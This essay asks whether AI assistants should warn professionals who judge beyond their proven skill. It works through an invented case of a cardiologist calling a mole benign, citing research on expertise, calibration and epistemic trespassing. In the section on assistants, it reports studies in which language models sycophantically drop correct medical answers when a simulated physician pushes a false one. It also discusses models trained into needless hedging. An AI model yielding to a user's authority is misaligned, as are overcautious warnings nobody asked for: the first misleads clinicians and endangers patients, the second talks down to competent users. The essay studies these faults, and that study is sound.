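# Should an AI system tell professionals when they are judging beyond their proven skill?

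## What it means to warn a professional about the limits of their skill

A competence warning is a statement to a professional that the matter at hand may lie outside their validated skill. The judgment they have just made may still be right. A skill is validated if someone has checked the person's accuracy at that kind of judgment against outcomes, or if the person learned it under conditions that produce accuracy. Supervisors and senior colleagues routinely give such warnings. Whether an AI system should give them is a newer question, and a practical one, because many professionals now use AI systems as they work.

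Some of the best data on professionals' use of AI come from medicine. The American Medical Association, a US doctors' organisation, surveyed physicians early in 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of respondents used AI for at least one task in their practice; 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% for help with diagnosis. Newsroom America's *Study* (2026), a brief summary of a Harvard Gazette report, put the number of doctors using AI at 556,200 and added that many ask it about matters outside their expertise. Doctors who ask have usually noticed the gap in their expertise already, so the harder case is a doctor who does not ask.

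### The cardiologist and the mole

In this invented case, a cardiologist with twenty years in practice is examining a man of fifty-eight who takes medication for an irregular heartbeat. He asks about a dark mole on his back. She tells him it is harmless and photographs it for the record. Afterwards she tells the AI assistant in her clinic's records system that the mole is benign and needs no follow-up, and asks it to draft the visit note. She finds out every week whether she has read a heart rhythm correctly, but nobody has ever compared her opinions of moles with biopsy results.

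The assistant could comply and write "benign mole, no follow-up". It could dispute the diagnosis: "In the photograph the border looks uneven and there are two shades of brown, which can be signs of melanoma. A dermatologist should see this before you record it as benign." Or it could comment on the kind of judgment she is making, without assessing this mole: "Telling harmless moles from melanoma takes practice with feedback, which cardiology does not usually provide. A dermatologist's opinion would be worth having." It could also draft the note as asked and attach either remark.

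The remark about the uneven border is a case warning, a statement that something about this decision looks wrong, with the reason. The remark about what cardiology teaches is a competence warning. Either can be true while the other is false. If a biopsy shows that the mole is harmless, the case warning was mistaken but the competence warning is still true. If she were instead a dermatologist who had judged thousands of moles and misread this one at the end of a long day, the case warning would be correct, and a competence warning would be false and irritating.

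Warnings about a case and warnings about a professional's skill also rest on different evidence. Without the photograph, the assistant would have no basis for a case warning, but it could still base a skill warning on the record that the user is a cardiologist and the subject is a mole. Case warnings are already in clinical use. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an alert from AI Consult, a tool in Kenyan clinics, that told a clinical officer to check a feverish infant's heart because the heart rate was high. The alert was about the infant and did not mention the officer's training.

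Melanoma suits the example because researchers have measured how well different doctors recognise it. The University of Washington's *Who will you contact about that worrisome skin lesion?* summarises a review of 100 studies, led by Jennifer Chen, in which primary-care physicians recognised 37.5% of melanomas and experienced dermatologists recognised 76.9%. On the more common basal cell and squamous cell cancers, primary-care physicians caught slightly more than dermatologists (81.4% compared with 79.0%), but with more false alarms. Dermatologists still recognised more melanomas when both groups had views from a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier with a light. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) reports rates of 49.5% for primary-care physicians and 85.7% for experienced dermatologists.

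None of these figures is for cardiologists. The cardiologist in the example probably judges fewer moles than a family doctor does, so she is unlikely to do better, but that is an inference. She is also probably right about this mole. Chen stressed that the vast majority of lesions in primary care are benign, so a doctor who cannot recognise melanoma could call every mole harmless for years, nearly always be correct, and might not discover the problem.

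The assistant might have good grounds to disagree with her. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a meta-analysis, found that AI systems detected 80.9% of melanomas and dermatologists detected 78.6%, with about the same rate of false alarms. A general-purpose assistant judging from a phone photograph may well do worse than those systems.

### Assistants, decision aids and the ways they go wrong

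The assistant in the example is a large language model, like ChatGPT or Claude, which NPR explains as a system trained on much of the internet that can generate text in response to instructions. It is one kind of decision aid, a tool that offers advice on a decision but leaves the decision to a person. A calculator that prints a patient's risk of stroke is also a decision aid, but only the language model can discuss its advice, and a user can sometimes get it to change advice that was right.

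Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. Suppose the cardiologist is 95% sure of each of twenty heart-rhythm readings and gets nineteen right. She is perfectly calibrated on heart rhythms. If she is also 95% sure about each of twenty moles and gets fourteen right, she is overconfident about moles by 25 percentage points. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, apply to people's confidence in their own judgments:

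$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{N}\left(n_1\,|a_1 - c_1| + n_2\,|a_2 - c_2| + \dots + n_K\,|a_K - c_K|\right)$$

Expected calibration error measures how far a professional's stated confidence is from the share of her judgments that are correct. Her judgments are grouped by stated confidence, and the gap between average confidence and the share correct is calculated for each group. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of judgments in each group. The cardiologist's forty judgments all fall into one group, with an average confidence of 95% and thirty-three correct, so her error is 12.5 percentage points. This overstates her error in cardiology and understates it in dermatology, so a single score for all of a professional's judgments is not much use for deciding when to warn her.

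Over-reliance is following a system's advice when the advice is wrong. For example, the cardiologist is about to refer a patient, but the assistant calls his melanoma harmless and she sends him home. Under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right, as when the assistant flags a melanoma and she overrules it. Both terms describe what she does, not how much she trusts the assistant. Ma and colleagues note that people who report more trust in a system do not necessarily rely on it more sensibly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that definition, getting professionals to defer more often does not in itself make their reliance more appropriate.

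Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In the example, the assistant's reading of the photograph points to melanoma, but it writes "benign" because the user said so. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 500 medical questions. A simulated user, sometimes introduced as a board-certified physician, asserted a false answer to each question. When the user challenged an answer that the model had already got right, the models gave in 9.0% of the time to physicians and 5.1% of the time to laypeople. After adjustment for differences between questions and between models, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for a physician. The overall rate in such exchanges ranged from under 1% to 14% across the five models, none of which is among the strongest now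 in use.

The extra deference to physicians is an example of authority bias, a model's tendency to give a claim more weight because of the speaker's rank. To warn professionals about the limits of their competence, a model would have to consider whether their expertise fits the subject. Being a cardiologist would add weight to a user's judgment about a heart rhythm, but little to their judgment about a mole.

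### An argument in five premises

The argument that assistants should give competence warnings, and not only case warnings, rests on five premises:

1. Professionals often cannot sense where their skill ends.
2. A system can locate that point well enough.
3. Telling professionals about it improves their decisions.
4. A system can tell them without disrespect or manipulation.
5. Developers can train a model to do so without worse side effects.

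The following sections examine each premise. None is obvious, and some reasons to believe one are also reasons to doubt another.

In its ethics code, the AMA already asks physicians to recognise for themselves when they can and cannot give a patient appropriate care, and AMA course material describes practising "at the top of their expertise but not beyond it". The psychologists Kahneman and Klein give a reason to think that this asks too much. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argued that people cannot tell from how a hunch feels whether it comes from long practice or a crude mental shortcut, and that most professionals have real skill at some of their tasks and little at others, a pattern they called fractionated expertise.

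Some professionals do notice when they are judging beyond their skill, however. In *Comparison of Ophthalmologists versus Dermatologists*, doctors from both specialties judged difficult pigmented lesions around the eye. The ophthalmologists caught 33.3% of the malignant lesions and the dermatologists 46.9%. But the ophthalmologists seem to have known their limits, because they reported feeling very unsure about 80.8% of the benign lesions, compared with 17% for the dermatologists. If that is typical, many competence warnings would tell people what they already know. It may not be typical of ordinary work, because the researchers asked these doctors to rate their confidence. Nobody asks the cardiologist to do that while she dictates a note about something else.

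Kahneman and Klein give less support to the idea that a system could find the boundary. They thought the limits of true expertise were hard to determine, both for professionals and for the people who observe them, and an assistant is one more observer. Job title is the obvious clue, and it would work well enough for the cardiologist but not for a family doctor. A rule that family doctors cannot be relied on to spot skin cancer fits Chen's figures for melanoma but is wrong for basal cell and squamous cell cancers, where they catch as many as dermatologists do. An assistant might do better than a colleague if it had a record of a doctor's past judgments and how they turned out, but the cardiologist has no such record for moles.

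Even if the system correctly identifies where a professional's proven skill ends, saying so may not help. Ma and colleagues observe that overconfident people may dismiss correct advice, while underconfident people may rely too heavily on wrong advice. A competence warning that works will presumably lower the cardiologist's confidence about moles. We would then expect her to dismiss less of the assistant's correct advice and, quite possibly, to follow more of its wrong advice, with a net effect that depends on how often the assistant is right. The competence warning should also be compared with a warning about the case, not just with silence. An assistant that can read the photograph can tell her that the uneven border is already a reason to refer the patient. The competence warning has to add something to that, or be useful when the assistant cannot judge the mole at all.

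Whether the warning is respectful depends partly on what the cardiologist can do with it. She can answer a warning about the case by looking at the mole again, but she has no such quick reply to a remark about her competence, which may be part of why it would sting. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, asks the model to disagree with experts when it has good reason to and to volunteer information that a user would want. But it also lists needless warnings among the model's possible faults, along with condescension about users' ability to make their own informed decisions. It defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Telling the cardiologist how often doctors outside dermatology miss melanoma gives her evidence to reason with, but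 inventing an urgent deadline to frighten her into a referral would be manipulation, even if the referral was a good idea.

The last difficulty is training. Askell and colleagues worry that teaching a model a narrow habit can change its general character. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this does not serve the person, might develop a broader tendency to protect itself rather than meet people's needs. Similarly, a model rewarded for warning cardiologists about moles could start hedging with everyone, including cardiologists who ask about hearts. Developers who then trained the hedging away might bring back an assistant that writes "benign" because the doctor said so.

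## Where professional skill comes from and where it ends

The argument's first premise is that professionals often cannot sense where their skill ends. Much of the case for it comes from Kahneman and Klein. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who decide well under pressure, and Kahneman had spent much of his on experiments in which people's intuitions misled them. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition but found that they mostly agreed.

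### Two conditions for skill

The psychologist Herbert Simon held that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation calls up information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. A child recognises a dog this way without being able to say how. If intuition works like this, a professional can acquire it only under two conditions. The environment has to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what is true or what will happen next. The professional also needs enough practice to learn those cues, with quick, clear feedback.

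Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe research showing that these nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how, but when interviewers asked them about particular incidents, they described a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor who relied on habits learned from adult patients would have drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

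In his early research, Klein studied the commanders of firefighting companies. Most commanders thought of only one option, though he and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, and changed it or moved on to another only if it would not. This is a good method for someone with more than a decade of experience with fires, because there are usually signs before a burning building collapses.

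Stock pickers can have as much experience and learn much less from it. If public information could show that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price, so there is no reliable cue to learn. Kahneman and Klein say long-range political forecasting has the same problem. They cite Philip Tetlock's research, in which highly educated experts made long-term forecasts no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers did.

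Even valid cues can leave the outcome uncertain. A skilled poker player still loses hands, which is one reason a single bad outcome is poor evidence that a professional lacks skill. Feedback can also mislead. In the early twentieth century, one physician often predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. The cardiologist has a milder version of this problem, because most moles are harmless and her record will look good whether or not she can judge them.

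Time in the job is a weak guide to skill. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that the highest levels of skill take thousands of hours of experience, but that people stop improving when their cases stop challenging them. For example, ten thousand hours of elementary medical cases will not make someone a master diagnostician. They also report that superior performance in one domain transfers very little to others.

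An experiment they describe shows how specific a trained skill can be. Doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of the features visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Residents, the novices, did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family practitioners and dermatologists did worse with the list, presumably because it disrupted a routine that already led them to the features that mattered. An assistant that points out every visible feature of a mole might therefore help a beginner and hinder an expert.

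In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of tasks. He listed the professions in which experienced people performed well and those in which they performed poorly, and three professions appeared on both lists.

| Experienced people did well | Experienced people did poorly | On both lists |
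|---|---|---|
| livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | nurses, physicians, auditors |

Most people in the first column judge things that don't change or that obey known laws. Most in the second predict what people will do, and may wait years to learn whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein had the professions in both columns in mind when they wrote of fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, can be good at judging accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Feedback probably explains part of the difference. Auditors can eventually find out whether a customer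 paid, but they may never find out about a fraud they missed.

Dermatologists have shown that people can learn the cues for judging moles, so by this test the cardiologist lacks only the feedback needed to learn them. A stockbroker has no such cues to learn, so feedback would not help.

### Whether professionals can feel the limit

If Kahneman and Klein are right that people cannot tell where a hunch came from by how it feels, the cardiologist cannot feel the difference between her skilled readings of heart rhythms and her guesses about moles. Her confidence depends largely on how consistent her information is, so several weak clues that repeat one another can make her very confident.

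Kahneman had experienced this himself. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training, and each time he felt that he knew the candidate and could predict how he would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. Kahneman accepted the statistics but felt just as sure about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. His experience is discouraging for anyone who hopes to help professionals by telling them about their limits, because even his own results, the best warning he could have had, did not change how the next judgment felt.

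Several research teams have measured how closely confidence follows accuracy in medicine. In a 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues, 118 American general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They rated their confidence out of 10 as they received the patient's history, then the physical examination findings, then the test results. *Bold and Wrong* discusses the study with one of its researchers. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* tested interns in a similar way, and *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* used seven cases of mouth lesions.

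| Who | Cases | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General internists | easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| General internists | harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |
| Medical interns | easy | 65% | 6.3 |
| Medical interns | difficult | 40% | 5.4 |
| Dentists and dental students | case with most correct answers | 69.8% | 7.2 |
| Dentists and dental students | case with fewest correct answers | 34.9% | 6.3 |

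If we read the internists' ratings as percentages, they were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and about 58 on the harder ones. We can't apply the larger figure to ordinary practice, because the researchers chose those cases for their difficulty and almost everyone failed them, and any group will look overconfident on such cases. The more useful result is that confidence changed little when accuracy fell sharply. Confidence also affected what the doctors did, since the more confident ones asked for fewer further tests. The doctors asked for more reference material on the harder cases, but *Bold and Wrong* reports that they generally did not seek more tests or consultations.

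The interns' study also tested whether more confident interns were more accurate. Differences in confidence accounted for 18% of the differences in accuracy on easy cases and 2% on difficult ones. Feedback on their performance, or information about the correct diagnosis, strengthened the link on easy cases but not on difficult ones. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, a study of internal medicine residents, the figure was 3%. These percentages probably understate how well trainees know their own skill, because scores on a single set of cases depend partly on luck, which weakens the link.

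The evidence on when the residents wanted help is harder to explain away. They wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of the cases they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who could sense the limits of their skill would ask for help mainly on the cases they were about to get wrong.

Yet the same residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and put more effort into them. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of facial melanoma, found a similar pattern. Accuracy did not seem to follow the participants' confidence, but it roughly matched how difficult they thought the case was. They diagnosed many of the "easy" lesions without error, even when they said they were not confident. So doctors may notice that a case is hard without becoming suitably unsure of their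 answer. Kahneman and Klein similarly argued that experts can be good at noticing when something in a situation does not fit, but are poor at telling which of their own intuitions are sound.

They also report evidence against the premise. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. A forecaster knows that people elsewhere understand their own local weather better, and a structural engineer knows when a question needs a chemical engineer. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. They give no figures, and the observation comes from the kinds of expert Klein had chosen to study. But it fits the ophthalmologists who did worse than dermatologists at judging lesions around the eye and said they were very unsure.

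The study of ophthalmologists matters because it is the only one of these studies in which professionals judged cases that belong largely to another specialty. The internists and dentists were working in their own fields. We therefore have good evidence that doctors misjudge how well they are doing on hard cases in their own field, but much less evidence that they fail to notice when they have left it. If asked about the mole, the cardiologist might well say she was not very sure.

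*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a study in dermatology, suggests that judging one's own confidence takes the same knowledge as making the diagnosis. If so, a doctor who is not a dermatologist is badly placed to notice her own mistake about a mole. But she can know that she is not a dermatologist without knowing any dermatology, and the ophthalmologists may have been relying only on that kind of knowledge.

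### Judging in someone else's field

Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment in a field where they lack competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested the idea and found no benefit, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

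The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly, a person needs enough of its evidence and enough skill to interpret that evidence.
2. A trespasser lacks the evidence, the skill or both.
3. So a trespasser's judgment is not reliable or responsible, even if it happens to be true.
4. Trespassers who recognise this have a reason to be less confident, unless they have a good defence.
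5. Good defences are rare.

The fourth step describes what a competence warning is meant to do. When the cardiologist learns that she is trespassing, she gains evidence about how she formed her opinion of the mole, but not about the mole itself. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. Ballantyne's principle applies only to people who recognise that they lack another field's evidence or skill, and the assistant's warning could help them recognise it.

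A cardiologist who judges a mole at a glance might reply that nobody needs every available method. A mechanic who has run a quick, fairly reliable test on an engine can ignore a slower one. Ballantyne accepts this about the mechanic, who has good reason to trust the quick test. The cardiologist would need a similar reason to trust her glance.

Ballantyne considers three defences she could offer. The first is that dermatology has nothing relevant to add, which is plainly false here. The second is that her own evidence settles the question, but a glance does not rule out melanoma. The third is that her skill carries over, since she has spent twenty years finding subtle patterns in heart tracings. He thinks this last defence will be among the most common, and he answers it with research on how learning transfers.

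That research gives her a little support. In a 1908 experiment, which other researchers repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had first been told how water bends light adjusted faster when the depth changed, but the new task was almost the same as the old one. In a later study, historians and high school students interpreted documents about a battle of the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, followed by other historians and then the students. Skill seems to fade as the work gets further from the field where someone learned it, and it is hard to know how much remains without a track record in the new field.

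The cardiologist can still look. Ballantyne objects to holding a confident opinion about such a question, not to investigating it. He also allows experts to make conditional claims, so she could write in her note, "If a dermatologist agrees that this is benign, it needs no follow-up," without trespassing.

DiPaolo (2022) thinks that Ballantyne misidentifies what is wrong with trespassing. An account of the fault should cover trespassers who never admit to it, such as Pauling. It should also explain why it matters that the trespasser is an expert, since anyone can hold an opinion on too little evidence. In DiPaolo's view, trespassing is an abuse of expert authority that neglects how vulnerable laypeople are when they rely on experts. The patient with the mole cannot tell that his cardiologist is less reliable about skin than about hearts.

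The two accounts suggest different moments for a warning. If the cardiologist's fault is excess confidence, an assistant has a reason to speak whenever she forms even an idle opinion about a mole. On DiPaolo's account, the fault lies in how her authority affects the patient, so the time to speak is before she reassures him or signs the note. An assistant that followed his account would speak less often, which counts in its favour as a guide for software that people use all day.

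Other critics think that crossing into another field is often justified. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. A cardiologist, for example, knows a good deal about kidneys because many of her patients have both heart and kidney trouble. Levy and Varley think she still needs a sense of how and to whom she should defer. *Friend or Foe?* recommends a more charitable attitude to trespassers, some of whom have made major discoveries.

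In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* the economics writer Noah Smith asks who decides where one field ends and another begins. He observes that, in practice, experts are people whom other experts accept as experts, and such a group can control a field without having the skill it claims. His examples include a school of macroeconomists who cited one another and won Nobel Prizes for models that, in his view, bore little resemblance to reality. Outsiders can expose such groups and bring new ideas. He quotes a study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make people wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group was better at finding novel solutions for the others' fields than for its own.

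The benefits that Smith describes mostly come from ideas that other people can test before anyone relies on them. The cardiologist is instead answering a dermatological question about one man, and nobody will check her answer. Smith's point about gatekeeping is harder to dismiss, because an assistant that relied on job titles would enforce whatever boundaries the professions had set for themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* adds that outsiders who try to work out which expert to trust are themselves doing something very like trespassing, and an assistant could be one of those outsiders.

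Part of the answer is to define the limits of a professional's skill by results. A family doctor who had predicted several hundred biopsy results, and had usually been right, would have validated skill at judging moles whatever her title, while a specialist in a field where judgments are never checked might have none. Few professionals have such a record, so an assistant will often have to rely on cruder signs, and Smith's objection still applies in those cases.

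### Four kinds of boundary

Professionals can reach the limits of their skill in more than one way, and a warning that suits one can be useless for another. The word "trespassing" suggests only the case where a professional enters an area in which other people are competent.

The mole is outside the cardiologist's field. There are cues for judging it, which other people have learned and she has not. "Ask a dermatologist" is good advice because a dermatologist is probably much better than she is at recognising melanoma. Where the specialist is no more accurate, a referral takes up the patient's time with little benefit.

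An unusual case within her own field calls for a different warning. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding, and weather forecasters, who predict temperature better than hail. For the cardiologist, it could be a heart tracing from a patient whose heart lies on the right side of his chest, where the usual rules for reading tracings mislead. She needs to hear which feature makes this case unlike the ones she learned from, so that she stops relying on recognition and works the problem out, or finds a colleague who has seen more such patients. It would be absurd to tell her to consult a cardiologist, and wrong to question her general competence. Klein regards noticing such anomalies as a mark of real expertise, so she may already be doing it. But these cases most resemble the ones in which the internists' confidence barely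 fell, so the evidence that professionals need a warning is stronger here than it is for moles.

Some questions, which Ballantyne calls hybridized, need several fields at once. Suppose a dermatologist wants to cut out a mole, and the patient takes a blood thinner for his heart. Whether the patient should stop taking it before the operation depends on his risk of a stroke, which the cardiologist can judge, and on how badly the wound is likely to bleed, which the dermatologist can judge. If the assistant sends the whole question to the dermatologist, he will have to judge the stroke risk, which is outside his field. The assistant would do better to tell the cardiologist which part she can answer and who can answer the rest. Ballantyne similarly suggests that experts who enter another field should work with a colleague from that field who can test their answers.

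When a question draws on several fields, experts can end up disputing who is qualified to answer it. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* accuses a Canadian panel on breast screening of epistemic trespassing, because nephrologists (kidney specialists) chaired it in 2011 and 2018 and its members included no breast surgeon, radiologist or oncologist. The complaint has some force, since specialists in those fields know things about breast cancer that a nephrologist does not. But deciding whether a country should screen healthy women also requires interpreting large trials and weighing false alarms against lives saved. A career in reading mammograms does not by itself teach either skill, so an assistant that warned only the nephrologists would be taking sides.

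Some judgments are unreliable no matter who makes them. Suppose the cardiologist has used a new heart valve, thinks it excellent, and wonders whether to buy shares in the company that makes it. She may be right about the valve. But it would be bad advice for an assistant to refer her to a financial analyst because she is outside her field. According to Kahneman and Klein, analysts may be skilled at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially, but not at judging whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst would probably sound surer than she does, and she might become more confident without being more likely to be right. It would be more useful to warn her that nobody can make this judgment reliably, and that she should not stake much on anyone's opinion, including her own.

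A simple formula may do better than any specialist when the cues are weak but not absent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the humans in 8, and there was no difference in 65. The rules were often wrong too, but they used weak cues the same way every time, which people fail to do. They had a clear advantage in predicting job turnover, among other tasks. If the cardiologist is choosing between job applicants and trusts her feel for people, an assistant should not send her to a professional recruiter, since personnel selectors are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. It could suggest that she score every applicant on the same few criteria and add up the scores.

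People do not reliably make these distinctions for themselves. *Too humble for words* discusses experiments that led people to feel intellectually humble. They became less confident about subjects where experts are unreliable, which may have done them good, but also about subjects where expert testimony is sound, and there they lost knowledge they had been right to rely on. A vague reminder that everyone has limits could likewise make the cardiologist less sure of her judgments about heart rhythms as well as moles.

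## How a system could tell that a judgment lies beyond a person's skill

The argument's second premise is that a system can tell where a professional's skill ends well enough to warn about it. The evidence could come from how the cardiologist learned to judge moles, or from how her judgments of them have turned out.

### Job titles and conversation

A job title is evidence of what feedback someone has learned from. Cardiology gives little feedback on moles, so an assistant told only that a cardiologist is judging a mole can infer with fair confidence that the judgment is outside her validated skill. This inference would be wrong for the rare cardiologist who trained in dermatology first. A title helps less with a family doctor, and it doesn't help when a cardiologist reads an unusual heart tracing, because all heart tracings fall within cardiology. The assistant needs no information about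 the user when the judgment is about share prices, because nobody judges them reliably. Users can also claim titles falsely, and a later section covers how models react to such claims.

A system might learn more from what a person says than from their job title. Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025), in *RecQuest*, tested this with 515 conversations in which people used a chatbot to shop for a product such as a laptop or camera. Each participant first took a test of 30 factual statements about the product. The researchers classed the bottom fifth as novices, the top fifth as experts and everyone else as intermediate. Language models then guessed each person's level from the conversations. Models given only instructions were right between 21% and 49% of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 52%. Guessing "intermediate" every time would have done about as well, since roughly three-fifths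 of the participants were in that group.

The experts did name more specific product features than the novices, about nine per conversation compared with about seven. But a clue like that could mislead an assistant about the cardiologist, who can describe a mole's border and pigmentation in fluent medical language without being able to tell whether it is dangerous.

Asking people to rate themselves worked no better. Shoppers who called themselves experts found the right product 36% of the time, and self-described novices found it 44% of the time. When the researchers used test scores to separate experts from novices, the experts did slightly better.

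Having more of a person's messages may not help much either. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, gave seven models the messages that one company's staff had exchanged on Slack, a workplace chat service, over more than seven years. The models estimated how well each of 27 people knew various topics, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their estimates differed from the people's own ratings by 21 to 33 points on average. If those ratings were spread evenly over the scale, answering 50 every time would be off by an average of 25. The models did badly on people who had written very little, but beyond that point thousands of extra messages did not steadily improve the estimates. Some of the error may come from the self-ratings, which are a poor measure of knowledge. Newer models may also interpret conversations better, though they would still be limited to what people wrote down.

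An assistant might learn more by asking the cardiologist whether she usually hears what the biopsy showed. She can answer that without judging her own ability.

### A record of past judgments

Results would be better evidence than talk, but most professionals do not produce enough of them. Surgeons' results are among the most closely tracked, and *Individual surgeon mortality rates* examined British figures for surgeons who remove bowel cancers. The typical surgeon reported 55 operations in three years, and about 3% of patients nationally died within 90 days. Suppose one surgeon's true death rate is 9%, three times the norm. With 55 operations, the usual statistical check would flag this surgeon only about 20% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take more than 200 operations, or about eleven years at the typical pace.

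The review *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes an analysis of 2,724 physicians at 51 Illinois hospitals that found a median reliability of 0.1 for such measures. A reliability of 1 would mean that differences in results came entirely from differences between surgeons, so at 0.1 most of the apparent differences in skill are noise. Rare diseases make this worse. If one mole in a hundred is a melanoma, the cardiologist would have to judge a thousand moles to see ten melanomas.

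The record is also likely to be misleadingly incomplete, because people often see the outcome only for the option they chose. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge released him. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients receive the definitive test that would confirm or refute the first result.

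Suppose the cardiologist judges a thousand moles, ten of which are melanomas. She sends forty for biopsy, and four of those are melanomas, so she has missed six. But her record contains four cancers found, thirty-six false alarms and no missed cancers. Anyone who took it at face value would conclude that she refers patients too readily. Some of the six patients she missed will eventually get a diagnosis, but perhaps years later and at another clinic.

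A statistician could try to correct for this by assuming that moles with similar descriptions are equally dangerous, whether or not anyone biopsied them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the decision-maker may have had information that nobody recorded. For example, the cardiologist may have left a mole alone because the patient said he'd had it since childhood. Another approach uses differences between decision-makers. If a few doctors biopsy nearly every mole, their results give some idea of what the others are missing. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier work of this kind. It studies patients after cardiac arrest, whose treatment determines whether anyone observes their recovery.

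Even a complete record partly reflects luck, and *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that outcomes are therefore the wrong measure of a decision's quality. This is a serious problem for judging someone's choice of treatments. It matters less for diagnosis, since the mole either was or was not a melanoma when the cardiologist looked at it.

### Predicting errors from similar cases

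A system without a long record could still estimate how a person would do if it could work out the rules that the person follows. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried this on a simple task. Volunteers saw a person's age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers wanted each volunteer's correctness likelihood, the estimated probability that this volunteer would be right about a given case. Their method has four steps:

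1. The volunteer judges 20 cases without help.
2. Software fits a decision tree to those judgments and converts it into rules, such as "if the person has a degree and works more than 40 hours a week, predict more than $50,000".
3. The volunteer corrects any rules that do not match how he or she decided.
4. For each new case, the software finds the ten most similar cases with known answers, applies the volunteer's rules to them and checks how often the rules are right. Closer cases count for more.

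The last step uses this formula:

$$CL = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,w_i c_i + (1-w_i)\times 0.5\,\right], \qquad w_i = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + d_i}$$

Here $CL$ is the correctness likelihood and $N$ is the number of similar cases. For each similar case, $c_i$ is 1 if the volunteer's rules give the right answer and 0 if they do not, $d_i$ is its distance from the new case, and $w_i$ is its weight. The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and the researchers set it to 2. With three similar cases instead of ten, the calculation might go like this:

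| Distance | Weight | Volunteer's rules | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | right | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | right | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.25 | wrong | 0.375 |

The contributions add up to 2.125, and dividing by three gives a correctness likelihood of about 0.71.

The 0.5 in the formula stands for a coin toss, and distant cases contribute close to that amount whatever the rules predict. If all three cases were at a distance of 18, the estimate would be only 0.55 even if the rules got every one right. A low estimate can therefore mean that the person handles such cases badly, or that there are no similar cases to learn from, as with an unusual heart tracing. For moles, 0.5 is also a poor default, since calling every one harmless would be right far more than half the time.

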